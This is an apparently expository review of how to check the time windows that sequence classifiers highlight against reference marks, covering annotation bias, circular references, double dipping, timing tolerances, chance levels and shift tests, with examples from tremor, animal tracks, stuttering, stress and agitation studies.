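For several activities, the team also collected marks from more than one technician and scored the classifiers only where the technicians agreed. This removes some bad marks. It also removes faint or brief events, which people are most likely to disagree on, and so can make a classifier look better than it is.

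If a team rewatches the video only where the classifier and the marks disagree, it will correct the errors in the marks that count against the classifier and leave the ones that favour it. Rechecking a random sample of matches along with the mismatches, without showing the reviewer the classifier's output, would reduce this bias. In the sheep dataset, an expert compared every marked sequence with the accelerometer trace and corrected inconsistencies, including timing differences of up to 3.2 seconds. This makes the data better for training, but the marks are no longer fully independent of the sensor.

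### Marks made on the spot and from memory

When there is no camera, the people wearing the sensor can mark their own data. Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven (2023), in *A Matter of Annotation*, asked 11 people wearing smartwatches to do this for two weeks. During the day, they pressed a button on the watch and used a phone app to mark when an activity began and ended. In the evening, they wrote a diary from memory. In the second week, they also marked their activities on a display of the sensor data.

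The button and the app gave more precise times than the diary but missed between 41 and 57 percent of activities, depending on the method and the week. People forgot to press the button, or pressed it only at the start, and some refused to use the app because of privacy concerns. The diary missed 4 percent of activities in the first week and 8 percent in the second, but people often rounded the times to the nearest 5 or 10 minutes. More activities may have gone unmarked, since the researchers could count one as missing only if the person had marked it with another method.

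Classifiers did worse when trained on diary entries than on marks made with the button or the sensor display. In the first week, the average F1 score for six participants was 90.4 percent with the button and 83.0 percent with the diary. In the second week, the scores were 89.0 percent with the sensor display and 82.1 percent with the diary. The display mostly helped people who already knew how to read such data, and it seems to have confused some of the others. It also has the same drawback as the signal experts' labels in the tremor study, because the person marks the same trace that the classifier receives.

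All of these activities lasted at least 10 minutes. A diary rounded to 5 minutes cannot show which five-second segment contained tremor, and pressing a button moves the hand and may interrupt the tremor. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier tremor study in which two patients noted in a journal roughly when their symptoms occurred. Its researchers used each note to label a stretch of 20 to 40 minutes. Such notes can show whether a highlight falls in the right half hour, but not whether it falls in the right few seconds.

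### Letting software do the marking

Software could make marking much less work. In 2015, Wang, Olson and colleagues tested software that measured how much the video image changed and how loud the sound was in the range of human speech. It was 74 percent accurate for movement and 75 percent for speech, compared with the students' marks. It could not distinguish the patient from a visiting nurse, or a conversation from the television.

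Vision-language models take both images and text as input and can recognise what is in a scene. Schönfeldt, Maylor and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Annotation Burden in Physical Activity Research Using Vision-Language Models*, tested three of them on photographs from cameras that people wore during the day. The models had to classify the wearer as sedentary, lightly active or more vigorously active, without training on such photographs. The researchers compared the best model, LLaVA, with an image classifier they had trained on human labels from the same English study. The table shows the median scores for people whose photographs they had not used to develop the models.

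| Measure | LLaVA | Trained image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| F1, sedentary | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| F1, light activity | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| F1, moderate to vigorous activity | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Kappa, Oxfordshire (England) | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Kappa, Sichuan (China) | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Schönfeldt and colleagues conclude that such models could help mark sedentary time in populations similar to the one they were developed on. LLaVA has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so newer models may well do better. But a better model would not solve the timing problem in these data. The cameras typically took a picture every 24 seconds in England and every 84 seconds in China, so a tremor could begin and end between two pictures.

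In *A Vision-Based Algorithm for Assessing Head and Hand Tremor*, Netukova, Tesař and colleagues (2026) measured tremor directly from video of 30 people. Their measure of tremor strength agreed moderately to well with motion sensors, with a correlation-type score of 0.70 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging for using video as a reference in future, but agreement on tremor strength doesn't establish agreement on when tremor starts and stops.

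Automated marking software may also make the same errors as the classifier, a risk that human marks mostly avoid. If the software and the classifier are each wrong in 10 percent of windows and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 82 percent of windows (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they are wrong in the same windows, they will agree in every window, and comparing them will reveal none of the errors.

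LLaVA and the trained image classifier that Schönfeldt and colleagues tested both use an image-processing component from an earlier model, CLIP, and both did much worse in China. So if someone used LLaVA's marks to check a video classifier built on CLIP, both might misread the same unfamiliar scenes. But Schönfeldt and colleagues did not test whether the two models made errors on the same photographs, and the drop could have other causes, such as the longer gaps between pictures or less reliable human marks.

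The classifier and the marking software are probably less likely to make the same errors when the classifier uses a motion sensor and the software uses video. Brushing teeth can produce an accelerometer signal that resembles tremor, but video can show the toothbrush. To find out how much the errors overlap, people could mark a random sample of highlighted and other windows by hand and count how often the software is wrong in each group. If the software falsely marks tremor more often in highlighted windows, its marks will exaggerate how well the highlighted windows match real tremor.

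## Animal movement and bodily arousal compared with other measurements

People can recognise a shaking hand on video, even if marking it takes a long time. They cannot see a child's inner arousal or the moments when a worm moves differently because it has learned to avoid a smell, so researchers compare highlights of these with measured signals instead. This is a real check only if the measurement is independent, and often it is one of the classifier's inputs.

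### Highlights on the tracks of worms

DeepHL is software that helps biologists find how two groups of animals move differently. *Deep learning-assisted comparative analysis of animal trajectories with DeepHL* (Maekawa, Ohara and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of it on worms, insects, mice, bears and seabirds. A neural network learns from whole tracks to tell the two groups apart, and its attention weights highlight parts of each track.

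The network has a separate set of weights for each layer. DeepHL ranks the layers by how concentrated their weights are and how much the weights differ between the groups, and the user picks a layer near the top. The highlights therefore differ between the groups partly because the ranking is based on that difference. To help the user understand the highlights, DeepHL also correlates the weights with movement measures, such as speed and distance from the starting point.

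In the worm study, one group had been exposed to a repulsive odour and had learned to move away from it more efficiently. A camera recorded each worm's position once a second for ten minutes, which gave 162 tracks from exposed worms and 163 from the others. After training on 80 percent of the tracks, the network classified 93.9 percent of the rest correctly. The highlighted windows covered straight runs but not the stretches with complicated turns. Of all the movement measures, the moving average of speed correlated most strongly with the attention weights.

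The two groups had about the same average speed, so Maekawa and colleagues looked at how speed changed over time. They found the main rhythm of speed in each 128-second window. Cycles of about 64 seconds were more common in the exposed worms, and cycles of about 14 seconds in the others (p = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰).

This is good evidence that the groups move differently, but it does little to validate the highlights. The test used windows from the entire tracks, so it would have given the same result if the highlights had fallen on the turns. To check the highlights, the researchers would have to show that the groups differ more inside them than outside.

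### Why the same tracks cannot confirm a highlight

The correlation between attention and speed does involve the highlights, but the network calculates its attention weights partly from the recorded speed, and DeepHL calculates the moving average from the same numbers. If the camera misplaces a worm by a few millimetres for one second, the recorded speed jumps, and the attention weight and the moving average may both rise even though the worm did nothing unusual. A recording of the worm's nerve cells would not contain this error.

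The correlation is still useful as a description. The weights tend to be high when the worm moves fast, and a biologist can understand that much more easily than a list of weights. But the correlation can't show that the worm was using what it had learned at those moments.

The mouse study has the same limitation. It compared five normal mice with four whose dopamine-producing brain cells had been damaged to imitate Parkinson's disease. The researchers cut 52 ten-minute tracks into 966 segments of 30 seconds. The network classified 74.7 percent of the test segments correctly. Always answering "Parkinson's" would be right for about 61 percent. DeepHL splits its data at random, so segments from one mouse could be in both the training and the test data.

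The highlights on the normal mice fell on places far from where the track began. Attention correlated most strongly with the straight-line distance from the starting point, which was again an input. Maekawa and colleagues then designed a new measure, the greatest distance between a mouse's position and any of its positions within 60 seconds before or after. They compared it with two older measures by information gain:

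$$\text{IG} = H - \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n} H_s$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about which group a track belongs to. A threshold on the measure divides the $n$ tracks into two sets, and $H_s$ is the uncertainty remaining in set $s$, which contains $n_s$ tracks. A higher gain means the measure separates the groups better. The table also gives Cliff's delta, which is 0 if neither group tends to have higher values and 1 if every normal track has a higher value than every Parkinson's track.

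| Measure | Information gain | Cliff's delta (size) |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance within 60 seconds | 0.287 | 0.579 |
| Speed while walking | 0.269 | 0.648 |
| Speed of small movements | 0.184 | 0.548 |

The new measure has the highest information gain, which supports Maekawa and colleagues' conclusion that it is more useful than the older ones. But walking speed has the larger Cliff's delta, and the new measure's lead in information gain is tiny. Suppose a threshold puts 15 normal and 3 Parkinson's tracks on one side and 7 normal and 27 Parkinson's tracks on the other, for a gain of 0.28 bits. Moving one normal track from the first side to the second lowers the gain to 0.24, a change about twice as large as the new measure's lead over walking speed.

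The significance tests treat the 52 tracks as independent, although they come from only nine mice. The reported p-value for the new measure is 0.0003. With one average per mouse, the same test could not give a p-value below 2/126, or about 0.016, even if every normal mouse scored higher than every mouse in the other group.

### Choosing and testing a measure on the same animals

Maekawa and colleagues designed the distance measure after seeing the highlights on these mice, then tested it on the same mice. Statisticians call this double dipping. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulate a researcher who measures several candidates with some noise, picks the one with the highest result, and calculates an ordinary 90 percent confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value in less than 1 percent of the simulated datasets when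 the candidates did not really differ, and in 89 percent when one candidate was clearly the best.

Double dipping therefore matters most when the real difference is small. The worm result probably holds, since its p-value is extremely low and the network also classified unseen tracks well. The new mouse measure only narrowly outperformed walking speed, so that result is much less certain.

The usual solution is to choose the measure using some animals and test it on others. Another is to correct the p-value for the choice. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) does this for regions that a neural network has highlighted, by considering only inputs that would have produced the same highlight. Either solution would make the test of a group difference more trustworthy, but speed and distance still wouldn't be independent of the highlights, because the network received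 them as inputs.

In *Cross-species behavior analysis with attention-based domain-adversarial deep neural networks*, Maekawa, Higashide and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the speed of worms and mice, some of which had impaired dopamine signalling. The training discouraged the network from using differences between the species. The researchers derived a rule from the highlights that animals with impaired dopamine signalling cannot keep up a high speed. They then tested the rule on walking data the network had not seen, from 78 healthy people and 163 people with Parkinson's disease, and found a difference between the groups (p = 0.03).

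This is better evidence for the rule, because the people played no part in choosing it. But the direction of the difference is unclear from the published numbers. The effect size is 0.45 for mice and −0.32 for humans, although the test statistic is positive for both. The test also compares whole groups, so it cannot show that any particular highlight is in the right place.

### Arousal in children who stutter

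In *Psychophysiological Arousal in Young Children Who Stutter*, Sharma, Xiao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to distinguish preschool children who stutter from those who do not. They recorded heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which rises when the stress response causes sweating. The study included 70 children, and the only label on each 20-second record was the child's diagnosis.

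In one task, 38 of the children looked at unpleasant pictures and said "Buy Bobby a puppy" three times after each one. None of them stuttered. The classifier divided each record into overlapping two-second segments and used separate attention weights for each signal, because the signals do not always change at the same time. Its F1 score was 0.89 when children spoke after a picture, 0.73 when they told a story from a picture book, and 0.56 when they were at rest.

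These scores are uncertain because each test set contained only three children who stutter and three who do not. Tossing one coin per child to label all of that child's records would classify at least five of the six children correctly 11 percent of the time.

The researchers used SHAP to highlight the signals and times that mattered most, and averaged the results over the correctly classified test records. For speech after the pictures, SHAP mainly highlighted high skin conductance, faster breathing and heart rate that became more variable late in the record in children who stutter. Sharma and colleagues interpret the change in heart rate as arousal that builds while the child speaks. But the average comes from only three children who stutter, and a preschooler's heart beats only about three times in two seconds, so each variability value depends on very few beats.

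For individual children, they note that the SHAP values are largest where skin conductance peaks, and conclude that the method can identify personal patterns of arousal. This comparison is circular because skin conductance is one of the classifier's inputs. It shows that high skin conductance pushed the classifier towards "stutters", but not that the child was more aroused then for a reason connected with stuttering.

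Video would not be enough to check the highlighted windows either. Sharma and colleagues note that arousal can change without visible changes in behaviour, and that preschool children are too young to report their own state. A highlight may therefore be right even if the child looks calm to an observer.

### Support from earlier findings

Sharma and colleagues therefore compare the patterns with published findings. They write that many of them agree, and take this as a sign that the highlights are reliable. For example, they cite Tumanova, Wilder and colleagues (2020), who found in *Emotional Reactivity and Regulation in Preschool-Age Children* that children who stutter had a higher heart rate during a similar picture task.

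That study is probably not independent. It came from the same university and used the same phrase. Both studies had 18 children who stutter (16 boys and 2 girls) and an age range of 38 to 69 months. These are very likely the same children, so the agreement may only show that two analyses of the same heartbeats gave similar results.

A separate laboratory studied 72 other preschoolers. Walsh, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Sympathetic Nervous System Activity in Preschoolers Who Stutter*, measured skin conductance and pulse while the children spoke, opened and closed their mouths, or blew hard. Each of the two earlier studies supports one of the highlights and fails to support the other:

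| Signal | Highlights (2022) | Same university (2020) | Separate laboratory (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Higher in children who stutter | No significant difference | Higher in children who stutter |
| Heart rate | More variable late in the record | Higher in children who stutter | No significant difference |

The separate laboratory's skin conductance result is the best outside support for the highlights. However, Walsh and colleagues also found the difference in the tasks without speech, so the result does not support the idea that speaking under stress causes the difference.

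Tumanova and colleagues' averages suggest another explanation. Skin conductance was 3.2 microsiemens higher in the children who stutter before they saw any pictures (12.5 compared with 9.3), and 3.1 higher during the first set of unpleasant pictures. After the researchers adjusted for resting level, age and temperament, the two groups were practically equal. A classifier given unadjusted skin conductance could use a difference that existed before the pictures appeared.

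Sharma and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained a second classifier on changes from each child's resting state. Skin conductance was important there too. That result and the low score of the classifier for children at rest both count against the explanation. But in the earlier averages, skin conductance rose by about the same amount in both groups. The two teams processed the signal differently, so it is hard to say which result to trust.

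Neither earlier study can confirm when arousal occurred, because both compare averages over whole tasks, while the highlights mark particular seconds within a 20-second record.

### Recognising a task without recognising a mental state

A researcher could avoid circularity by leaving one signal out of the classifier and using it as the reference. For example, the classifier could receive breathing and heart rate, and the researcher could compare the time windows it highlights with skin conductance. This would help only if skin conductance shows when a person is stressed, not merely which task the person is doing.

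*Crouching Task, Hidden State* (Touati and Fekete, 2026) used 861 recordings of people taking a standard stress test with seven conditions: rest with eyes closed, rest with eyes open, waiting or instructions, practice or an upsetting challenge, and mental arithmetic at three levels of difficulty. Sensors recorded brain activity, heartbeat, skin conductance, eye movements, face and posture. A classifier predicted the current condition every two seconds and was right 84.97 percent of the time for people it had not been trained on.

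In the 147 test recordings with usable eye tracking, a classifier that received only eye data reached 90.3 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for the full classifier. Different tasks put different things on the screen, so a classifier that researchers often call a stress detector can identify the task from eye movements without detecting how stressed the person is.

Touati and Fekete then tested whether the classifier's output followed people's performance within a condition. This matters because two measurements can agree closely just because both change when the task starts. Suppose a researcher compares highlight scores with skin conductance in four windows:

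| Condition | Highlight score | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | 2 |
| Rest | 2 | 1 |
| Task | 8 | 9 |
| Task | 9 | 8 |

Highlight score and skin conductance have a correlation of 0.96 across all four windows. Within each condition, however, the window with the higher highlight score has the lower skin conductance, so the highlights can't be used to identify which moments of the task were most stressful.

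The study found a similar pattern. Over the whole arithmetic part of the test, including practice, the classifier's output had a correlation of −0.53 with reaction time. After the researchers subtracted each condition's average, the output no longer correlated with reaction time, correct answers or missed questions.

They also applied the classifier, without retraining, to 177 sessions in which people tracked moving discs on a screen. It separated rest from tracking with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, but easy from hard tracking with only 0.64. Its output correlated at 0.25 with how difficult people found the different levels. Among repetitions of the same level, the correlation was close to zero.

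### Heart and skin signals as a reference

Touati and Fekete also looked at the heart and skin signals directly, using a 40-second window from the start of each condition. The table shows some of the averages. The time between heartbeats usually varies less when a person is under strain.

| Condition | Variation between heartbeats (milliseconds) | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Skin conductance level |
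|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, eyes closed | 48.1 | 79.7 | 1.26 |
| Rest, eyes open | 52.2 | 78.6 | 1.30 |
| Waiting | 51.3 | 79.5 | 1.45 |
| Practice | 43.6 | 80.9 | 1.46 |
| Arithmetic, low | 41.8 | 81.6 | 1.51 |
| Arithmetic, medium | 39.5 | 81.4 | 1.54 |
| Arithmetic, high | 39.5 | 79.5 | 1.45 |

They conclude that the variation between heartbeats and the skin measures separate rest from tasks but do not rise or fall steadily with difficulty. Even the separation from rest depends on the measure. Skin conductance was as high while people waited as during the hardest arithmetic, and average heart rate was the same in both. A highlight on a waiting period would therefore match a reference based on skin conductance about as well as a highlight on the hardest task.

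The flat results do not prove that these signals fail to follow stress. The test adjusted its pace to each person's performance, so the three levels may not have felt very different. The heart figures also come from only 39 recordings that passed the quality checks in every condition. Without a separate measure of stress, the results cannot show whether the signals failed to reflect a real difference or there was little difference to detect.

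Time also complicates the comparison, because the conditions always came in the same order and later ones meant more fatigue and more time in the laboratory. In the study by Tumanova and colleagues, the average skin conductance of children who do not stutter rose from 9.3 microsiemens in the first rest period to 14.2 in the second. Highlights that tended to fall late in a session would therefore match high skin conductance because of their timing alone.

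Heart and skin signals can therefore serve as a rough reference for whether a highlight falls in a period of activity or rest, provided that the classifier did not receive them. For finer distinctions, a researcher should compare highlighted moments with others from the same task and similar times in the session. Touati and Fekete recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including behaviour and people's own reports, and recording where they disagree. They work for the company that makes the brain-activity headset used in the study, so they have an interest in recordings with many sensors, but their results support the advice. As the arithmetic became harder, people answered faster but made more mistakes, a pattern that a single performance score would have hidden.

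## Stress and agitation: how much timing error to allow

Skin conductance takes time to rise after a stressful event, and people take time to report one. A highlight can therefore mark the right event and still be seconds or minutes away from the reference time. Researchers allow for this by counting a highlight as a match if it falls within a set tolerance of the reference time, but a wider tolerance lets in more matches by chance.

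The two main studies here, one of stress and one of agitation, score detectors that give an answer for every minute or every few seconds. Scoring a sequence classifier's highlights also requires deciding how much timing error to allow, because it too compares one set of times with another.

### Where timing errors come from

Clocks can introduce timing errors. The collar sensors in the sheep dataset, for example, drifted by several seconds within a day. Errors can also come from observers, who can mark only what they have noticed, and from people who report on themselves, who rely on memory.

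The body's response to stress also adds delay. In *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025), Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave 45 people a mock job interview and a surprise arithmetic task over a video call. Signs of arousal began at different points within the stressful periods and continued well into the recovery period.

Models also make timing less precise. The stress detector in the same study calculates the variation between heartbeats over five minutes at a time. Its output for each minute is based on that minute and the 30 before it, so a stressful moment can affect the output for half an hour.

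### Ten minutes either side of reported stress

Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues then tested the detector in daily life. For a week, 87 Google employees wore a Fitbit and received phone prompts five to seven times a day about how stressed they had felt at a stated time. They answered on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as stress, and said how long they had felt that way, in ranges from "0-5 minutes" to "60+ minutes".

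Because these times are so imprecise, the researchers accepted any detection within 10 minutes of a reported episode. They marked the whole episode as found if a single detection overlapped it. They then removed that detection, so its extra minutes did not count as false alarms.

The detector found 47 percent of the stressed minutes and correctly rejected 91 percent of the others, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two) of 0.69. Guessing would normally score 0.5, but the timing tolerance raises that score. To measure by how much, the researchers moved each detected period to a random time in the same person's day, keeping its length, and scored the result. They repeated this 1,000 times.

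| Measure | Detector | Average of 1,000 shuffles | Share of the way from chance to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.63 | 16% |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 17% |

None of the shuffles scored as high as the detector, so the agreement is more than luck. But the detector's advantage over chance is only 6 points, and a reader who assumed a chance level of 0.5 would overestimate it at 19.

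The reference is also not fully independent. An older algorithm based on heart signals triggered some of the questions, and a nightly program found rises in skin conductance and asked people what had caused them. The new detector uses the same signals. A detector that responded to every rise in skin conductance could score better than the shuffled detections, because shuffling moves detections away from the rises. Its score would drop whenever people attributed a rise to heat or exercise. A permutation test can't show why two sets of times coincide more than expected.

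### Agitation that begins before anyone sees it

*Detecting Agitation Before Behavioral Escalation in Autistic Youth Through Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (2026) takes its reference times from video. Fifteen autistic children and teenagers each took part in two sessions. A clinician briefly created frustrating conditions, for example by removing a favourite item, and ended them at the first sign of distress. The participants wore movement sensors and a microphone, and seven also wore a device that measured heart and skin signals.

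Trained annotators went through the video frame by frame and marked when each episode of agitation began and ended. A second annotator marked 20 percent of the sessions. Their agreement was high, with a kappa above 0.85, when differences of up to one second were allowed.

That one second describes how closely two people agree about the timing of a visible sign. The child may already have been agitated before the sign appeared, since a racing heart is invisible on video, so the study treats the marked onset as the latest time agitation could have begun. A highlight that starts ten seconds before the mark may be correct, but one that starts ten seconds after it is late, so the tolerance should extend further before the mark than after it.

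The direction of the allowed timing error depends on the reference. If the reference is the moment when the clinician removes the item, a highlight on the child's reaction has to come afterwards, so accepting earlier highlights as well only adds chance matches.

The researchers tested how early their detector could recognise agitation by moving its 15-second input window back in time. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.724 when the window ended at the marked onset, 0.632 when it ended 15 seconds earlier, and 0.608 when it ended 30 seconds earlier. They tested only the first figure for statistical significance.

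The earlier figures may mean that agitation was already under way, or they may reflect autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring moments in a recording to resemble each other. The agitation study states that it cannot fully separate the two explanations. The labels for this period can also conflict, because calm examples could come from any stretch at least 15 seconds from a marked onset. The stretch from 30 to 15 seconds before an onset could therefore be a calm example in the main test and an agitated one in the test of early detection. Clinicians could review the early windows that the model flags to help settle whether agitation had already begun.

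A wide tolerance would be of little use in this dataset. Annotators marked 366 episodes for one participant. With a tolerance of thirty seconds either side of each onset, the windows would total about six hours if none overlapped. That is probably longer than the two sessions lasted, so almost any highlight would count as a match.

### How the tolerance changes the chance level

Suppose a recording lasts 600 seconds and contains five brief events, spaced well apart. A tolerance of 5 seconds on either side turns each event into a 10-second target, so the targets cover 50 seconds, or 1/12 of the recording. With 30 seconds on either side, they cover 300 seconds, or half the recording.

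Now suppose an attribution method highlights ten single instants. If these fall independently of each other and are equally likely to land anywhere, the probability that at least $h$ of the $n$ instants hit a target is

$$P(H \ge h) = \sum_{k=h}^{n} \binom{n}{k} c^k (1-c)^{n-k}$$

where $H$ is the number of hits and $c$ is the share of the recording that the targets cover. Here $n$ is 10.

| Tolerance either side | Share covered | Hits expected by chance | Probability of three or more hits | Hits needed to get below 5% |
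|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1/12 | 0.8 | 4% | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 1/6 | 1.7 | 22% | 5 |
| 20 seconds | 1/3 | 3.3 | 70% | 7 |
| 30 seconds | 1/2 | 5.0 | 95% | 9 |

Three hits out of ten are fairly good evidence if the allowed timing error is 5 seconds, but no evidence if it is 30 seconds. At 30 seconds, the probability of getting eight or more hits by chance is still 5.5 percent.

Researchers in other fields use similar calculations, for instance to test whether floods precede epidemics. The software package *CoinCalc* (2016) gives the probability that two series of random events would coincide at least as often as observed. One can also count in the other direction, by finding how many of the five events have a highlight nearby. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020) derives a binomial formula for that kind of count. The formula requires the events to be further apart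 than the tolerance, because otherwise a single highlight could match two events.

A known delay should be handled separately from an unknown timing error. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) includes a separate setting for the lag between two kinds of event. Suppose a bodily response reliably comes 20 seconds after its cause, give or take 5. A tolerance of 25 seconds either side would catch it, but would cover 5/12 of the recording in the example. Shifting the highlights back by 20 seconds and allowing 5 seconds either side covers only 1/12. The researcher has to know the delay beforehand, because trying many delays and keeping the best one produces chance matches.

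### Clustered highlights and time shifts

The formula assumes that the ten instants are independent, but highlights usually come in runs. Suppose the ten instants form two tight clusters of five, and each cluster either hits or misses as a whole. With a tolerance of 5 seconds, the probability that at least one cluster hits by luck, producing at least five hits, is $1 - (11/12)^2$, or 16 percent. The formula gives 0.07 percent for the same result.

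Shuffling individual time points has the same flaw, because it breaks up the clusters. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) warns that shuffling a series whose neighbouring values are related gives p-values that are too small. The stress study partly avoided this by moving whole detected periods, but it did not keep the gaps between them. If a person's detections tended to come close together, the shuffles spread them out.

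A better method is to shift all the highlights in time by the same amount, moving any that run off the end to the beginning. This keeps the clusters and nearly all the gaps, and changes only the alignment with the reference. Neuroscientists use such shifts to test whether two neurons fire together, and *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) develops a version of the method.

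*fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) gives a p-value that uses every possible shift. The paper applies it to correlations, but the same calculation works for counting matches:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{s=1}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}\{m_s \ge m_0\}}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of time steps, $m_0$ is the number of matches in the real alignment, and $m_s$ is the number after a shift of $s$ steps. The sum counts the shifts that produce at least as many matches as the real alignment. If 24 of the 599 possible shifts in one-second steps do so in the 600-second recording, $p$ is 25/600, or 4.2 percent.

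Moving a ten-second highlight by one second hardly changes it, so those 599 shifts amount to fewer than 599 separate comparisons. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) found that small shifts leave brain recordings partly aligned with the sounds people heard, and that recordings shorter than a few minutes allow too few sufficiently different shifts. With short recordings, researchers can instead add up the matches over many people, then recalculate the total many times, each time shifting each person's track by a different random amount.

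The test also assumes that, without a real link, every shifted track would be as likely as the original. This assumption fails if highlights and events both tend to occur early in a session. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), Harris avoids the jump from end to beginning by moving one series a limited number of steps in either direction, and proves that the test does not give too many false positives. But the proof requires that the shifted series behave the same way throughout. If it doesn't, it is safer to compare each reference with highlights from other people's recordings.

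### Overlapping windows are not separate tests

Many models divide a recording into overlapping windows. If each window overlaps the next by 75 percent, every moment falls into four windows, so one chance match can be counted four times.

Shi, Zhang and Shi measured the effect in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026). They simulated pairs of equally accurate classifiers and tested for a difference as if the windows were independent. A false difference should appear in 5 percent of such tests. It appeared in 5.4 percent without overlap, 8.5 percent with 50 percent overlap, and 16.9 percent with 75 percent overlap. On real movement data, the densest overlap produced nearly four times as many windows but less than twice as much information.

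The error is much larger when the conclusion is about new people. In a simulation where people and sessions differed, treating windows as independent gave a false difference 72.4 percent of the time. Comparing one average per person reduced this to 5.5 percent. For highlights, this means calculating one match score per person before testing whether the match is better than chance.

The agitation study also shows how much a score can rise when closely related windows end up in both the training and the test data, as may have happened in the walking study. The area under the ROC curve was 0.724 when the researchers tested on continuous blocks of time left out of training, and 0.994 when they randomly assigned balanced sets of windows to training and testing.

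### A premature beat in the middle of every segment

Tolerances also matter for coverage, the share of attribution inside a reference stretch. In *GCTRNet* (2026), Shi, Yang and Chen trained networks to distinguish normal heartbeats from premature ones that start in the lower chambers. Each input is a two-second segment centered on the beat being classified. They applied Integrated Gradients to 50 normal and 50 premature beats and measured how much of the attribution fell within three windows around the beat. The baseline model is the same network without the component that adds information from the whole segment.

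| Window around the beat | Width (seconds) | Uniform attribution | Baseline model | GCTRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Both models exceed the uniform level in every window. Widening the window from 0.30 to 0.60 seconds raises the baseline model's share by 0.12, but the share under uniform attribution would rise by 0.15, so the higher score does not indicate better agreement. The baseline model's share falls from about four times the uniform level to 2.4 times. Widening a window is especially risky next to a tall peak, as the test with the edges of the ECG masks showed.

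Uniform attribution is also too easy a standard here, because every beat is in the middle of its segment and a method that always highlighted the middle would do well. Exchanging highlights between segments would reveal such a method, because its score would stay the same. A time-shift test would not, because moving the highlight away from the middle would lower the score regardless of why the method had put it there.

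A model with a lower share can still classify better. GCTRNet had an average F1 score of 96.9 percent, compared with 93.6 percent for the baseline. A premature beat arrives early, so GCTRNet may be using the gap before it, which lies partly outside the window. Shi, Yang and Chen likewise say the broader spread is consistent with a model that uses context, but caution that it is not evidence about physiological causes.

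### Tolerances set by convention

Some fields have agreed on a tolerance so that researchers can compare results. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for software that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A detection counts if any part of it falls between 30 seconds before a seizure starts and 60 seconds after it ends. Its scoring rules also merge events less than 90 seconds apart and split those longer than five minutes.

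The tolerance is generous because seizures often begin and end gradually, so even experts find their limits hard to mark, and because an early alarm can help the patient. It also does little harm in long recordings. A one-minute seizure becomes a target of 150 seconds, which is 0.17 percent of a day but would be 25 percent of a ten-minute recording.

The splitting rule also works best in long recordings. If a detector marked an entire day as one seizure, the rule would split it into 288 five-minute events, nearly all of them false alarms. In a ten-minute recording, the rule would produce only two events, and at least one would match any seizure present.

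A wide tolerance hides delays in detection. *RobustSeiz* (2026) uses the SzCORE rules but also reports how early or late each detection began, because doctors treat a convulsive seizure as an emergency after five minutes and a late alarm uses up some of that time. Dan and colleagues themselves recommend reporting a second-by-second score as well.

The acceptable timing error differs for other kinds of events. Sound event detection, which finds sounds such as a dog's bark in a recording, commonly allows an error of about 200 milliseconds at the start of a sound. *Plasma Confinement Mode Classification Using a Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Network With Attention* (Matos, Menkovski and colleagues, 2020) states that two experts might place the same change in a fusion plasma a millisecond apart, which is ten time steps in its data. *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform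 discharges* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for finding the brief spikes that occur between seizures, concludes that no universal tolerance exists for recordings of these spikes.

The matching rule can matter as much as the tolerance. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which scores seizures in the style of SzCORE, lets one detection match several seizures. Under the one-to-one matching that Ma and colleagues describe, a detection that spans two spikes matches only one, and the other spike counts as missed. This rule is stricter on long highlights that cover many events.

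### When one lucky point earns full credit

Research on anomaly detection, which looks for unusual stretches in data from machines or websites, shows that a lenient scoring rule can be very misleading. For years, many studies used point adjustment, a rule that counts an entire anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 time steps are anomalous and form one stretch, and a detector flags 5 percent of all steps at random. On average it flags 5 anomalous steps and 45 normal ones, which gives an F1 score of about 0.07. It has a 99.4 percent chance of flagging at least one anomalous step, in which case point adjustment counts all 100 as detected. Precision then rises to 100/145 and recall to 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.82.

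Kim and colleagues found the same effect on real data in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022). Random scores reached an F1 of 0.80 to 0.97 with point adjustment, level with the best published methods, but only 0.08 to 0.23 without it. The stress study's shuffles matter because it uses a closely related rule, in which one overlapping detection marks a whole reported episode as found.

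Kim and colleagues proposed giving full credit only if the detector flags at least K percent of the stretch, and varying K to produce a curve. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports scores under the older rule, alongside the area under that curve.

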